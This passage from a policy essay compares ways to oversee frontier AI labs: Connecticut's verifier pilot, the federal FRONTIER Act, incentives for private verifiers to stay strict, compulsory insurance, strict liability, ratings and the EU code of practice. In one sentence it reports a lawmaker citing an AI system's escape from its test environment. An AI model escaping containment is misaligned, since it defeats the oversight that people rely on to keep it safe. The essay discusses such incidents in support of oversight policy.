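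In a reply to readers on Hyperdimensional, Ball accepts that lawmakers could weaken a certified lab's protection from liability. Above a certain level of harm, a certificate could create only a presumption that the lab had been careful, which a victim could try to rebut.

Connecticut offers a much smaller reward. Its pilot is part of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The state may approve up to five IVOs, and the pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes how certificates would work under an earlier version, which the final law replaced with substantially similar provisions. A company sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model could show the court its certificate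 if it covered that kind of harm. The company couldn't do so if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction, and the certificate wouldn't count in cases brought by the state.

This ties the certificate's value to harms that outsiders may suffer, without taking away their right to sue. But a company loses nothing else by going uncertified, and a court may give the certificate very little weight. According to Fathom, Virginia has so far only ordered a study of IVOs.

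The federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require an AI company to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would get access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and to a new Commerce Department official at the same time, and the public would see a redacted copy. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, by contrast, an inspector's warning never left the company.

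A company that had no IVO, or denied it access, could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A year without an IVO could therefore cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold but less than 2% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

The bill is weaker on what follows a bad report. The company must describe how it will respond, and the IVO must give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. But the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, though later regulations might. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model, and disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. "Catastrophic" here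 means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, so the sexualised images that Grok made would not count.

The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, so their reports would be much harder to recheck than the chimney readings in Gujarat.

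Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out two gaps. A lab with little revenue could avoid the strictest tier even if it spent far more than $10 billion. Officials could raise the computing-power threshold that brings a model under the law but could never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Congresswoman Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its test environment that week, apparently the Hugging Face case. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will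 have to reintroduce it.

| Design | Who selects and pays the verifier | What a certificate earns | What refusal costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | The lab | Good standing with the government | Penalties | Proposal |
| Ball's private governance and SB 813 | The lab | Protection from lawsuits | Only the lost protection | SB 813 failed |
| Connecticut's pilot | Normally the lab | Evidence to use in some lawsuits | Only the lost evidence | Starts October 2027 |
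| FRONTIER Act | The lab | Compliance with the law, but no shield from lawsuits | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In committee when last reported |

### Whether verifiers would stay strict

All of these designs let labs choose their verifiers, which AI Frontiers considers their main flaw. King replies that competition rewards good work, because no lab wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a lab may not want a strict one either, and bond issuers stopped hiring S&P for some deals after it upset them. Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares IVO checks to independent crash tests. This makes the checks sound more independent than they would be, because insurers pay for American crash-test ratings and carmakers can't choose a different tester.

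Supporters of licensed private verifiers rely mainly on the government's power to revoke licences. Hadfield argues that a verifier gains clients by being less burdensome but loses all of them if the government finds it has failed. The threat of revocation is credible when there are several verifiers, because companies can move to another one. Hadfield also doubts that industry would capture private verifiers more easily than public regulators, who face political pressure and often have small budgets. Still, Hadfield accepts that the system depends entirely on the government supervising verifiers well.

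Under Ball's plan, revoking a verifier's licence would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. Ball says a state would find this very hard to do, so the harm would have to be quite bad, and verifiers therefore care most about major harms. The difficulty also weakens the threat, because a state might hesitate to expose several leading labs to lawsuits when their shared verifier had been careless with one of them.

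The threat of losing a licence also depends on how often the government would discover a lenient report. Suppose a strict report would cost a verifier a client worth $30 million in profit, and its licence is worth $300 million. Leniency is then more profitable unless it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. Catastrophes are too rare to make the chance that high, so someone has to catch lenient assessments before one happens. If officials repeated one assessment in five and caught 60% of the lenient ones they repeated, a lenient verifier would face a 12% chance of losing its licence, slightly more than the 10% needed.

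The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. A verifier could also keep its licence after a client's failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the client ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing, though a cautious verifier might list every conceivable fault to protect itself.

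The bill would protect a licensed IVO, even a careless one, from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But patients and distributors were able to sue TÜV Rheinland over PIP's implants, and the bill would mostly remove the threat of such lawsuits for AI verifiers.

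The case for private verifiers is stronger on expertise and speed. Hadfield points out that the companies hold most of the knowledge of how advanced models behave, and that verifiers could raise private money to develop new tests. King expects former lab engineers and insurance specialists to join them. These recruits would know what to look for, but the engineers might hope to work for the labs again. Verifiers could update their methods without a new law, and the bill would let officials revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Setting up the system would take longer. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and large labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first compulsory assessments might come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

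### Insurance that puts the assessor's money at risk

An AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that labs hire. A lab would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay, explains that insurers can act as private regulators because reducing risk lets them cut premiums and attract customers, and every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. The design therefore addresses lenient assessment. It also addresses labs' refusal to be assessed, since going without insurance would be illegal, and it doesn't depend on labs' customers caring about safety.

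Insurers would have to estimate the risk, which is hard when the harm is rare and very large. Car insurers, by comparison, can learn from thousands of crashes every year. Suppose nobody knows whether a lab's chance of causing a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 per year. An annual premium that just covers the expected loss would be $100 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. The chance that ten such labs would operate for ten years without a disaster is 37% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower one. After ten years without a disaster, an insurer that began by considering both risks equally likely would still give the higher one a 29% chance, and by then the labs would have replaced their models many times.

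CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' difficulties mainly to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't verify clients' security well enough to discipline them. A law that gave AI insurers the access that IVOs would get could provide some of the missing information, but not a record of past disasters.

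Ball also thinks that insurers lack the data to model AI risks, and hopes certification will allow enough real-world use to produce it. A reader of Hyperdimensional objected that certifiers face the same problem. The objection is fair, because a body that can't tell whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 can't certify that it is acceptably low. A certifier can still check whether a lab has taken known precautions, but so can an insurer. Insurers could refuse cover to labs without basic safeguards, and learn from smaller claims, such as those for damage an agent does to a customer's systems. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer used the results of peer reviews in a similar way.

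Insurers also pay nothing for damage above a policy's limit, so the judgment-proof problem returns. A single flaw in a widely used model could also trigger claims from thousands of businesses at once, whereas car crashes are mostly independent.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers itself, through a compulsory scheme with premiums based on each developer's risk. A government can absorb larger losses than an insurer, but it would still have to estimate the risk, and labs could lobby for low premiums. Trout accepts that even governments couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's survival.

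Shared liability of the kind Friedman proposes might lead labs to set up mutual insurance, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Many of the largest American law firms have done this, even though they compete for clients. Labs understand the technology better than outside insurers do, but they could agree on weak standards if they all expected a disaster to be unlikely or expected the government to rescue them.

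### Strict liability

Compulsory insurance matters most if the law makes labs pay for the harm they cause. At present, victims who sue over an accident often have to prove that a lab was negligent. Under strict liability, the lab pays even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the way many places treat dangerous animals, where a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

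The difference between negligence and strict liability is largest for precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $50 million on average. If judges don't know the safeguard exists, a lab that leaves it out won't seem negligent and won't have to pay, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Under strict liability, the lab would gain $40 million on average by buying it. This makes strict liability useful for a new technology, because labs usually know of safeguards long before courts do.

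Strict liability also makes a certificate less useful in court, since proof of care is no longer a defence. A lab would seek certification only if it lowered the lab's insurance premiums or helped prevent accidents. A lenient certificate would then be worth little, because the lab would still have to pay for any harm it caused.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and could push labs into their customers' businesses. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't control what others do with it, but might have to pay for the harm that results. A lab that is responsible for its customers' mistakes might prefer to offer legal or medical services itself. Ball adds that companies tend to ignore risks that would ruin them anyway. Strict liability would probably work better for cyberattacks than for false news, which victims can rarely trace to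 one company.

### Published ratings and the European code

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, published a proposal for a voluntary rating system modelled on American film ratings. An independent body would label AI products as, for example, suitable for children or checked by experts for medical use. State attorneys general would sue companies that misused the labels. The proposal suggests a council of developers, consumer groups and academics who would serve limited terms. It doesn't settle who would choose and pay the assessors. A rating would bring a company customers' trust and perhaps some protection in court, and a company that refused one would miss out only on those benefits.

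A rating like this could help parents choose a chatbot, but it would do little for outsiders whom an AI system might harm, because they are not the ones reading the label. Prosecuting false labelling would discourage the worst abuses, but regulators can take a long time to act, as the case of TRUSTe's seal shows. Fathom, which favours voluntary certification, concedes in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that voluntary standards bind only the companies that opt in, and that legal responsibility makes oversight enforceable.

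The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their legal duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

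OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed as signatories.

Signing the code is a poor guide to how careful a company is. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta scored higher than both Mistral and xAI, though it was the only one of the three that had refused to sign. Companies may sign mainly to reduce legal risk, or refuse because they object to particular terms. The law behind the code matters more, because it applies even to companies that refuse to sign. The Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint independent experts, so it doesn't have to rely on an assessor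 the lab has chosen.

### Making business customers check

Fines and lawsuits can penalize developers even when their customers don't care about harm to outsiders. Hadfield also suggests giving business customers a reason to care. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose how they trained and tested them. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country.

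A lab that refused to register would then lose customers, even if none of them objected to its conduct. The government could also suspend a dangerous model's registration, which would quickly cut off its sales. As proposed, registration requires only disclosure, so a lab could stay registered while admitting to serious risks. A government could also require a certificate, but buyers would check only that it was valid. Officials would still have to make sure the verifier had done its work properly.
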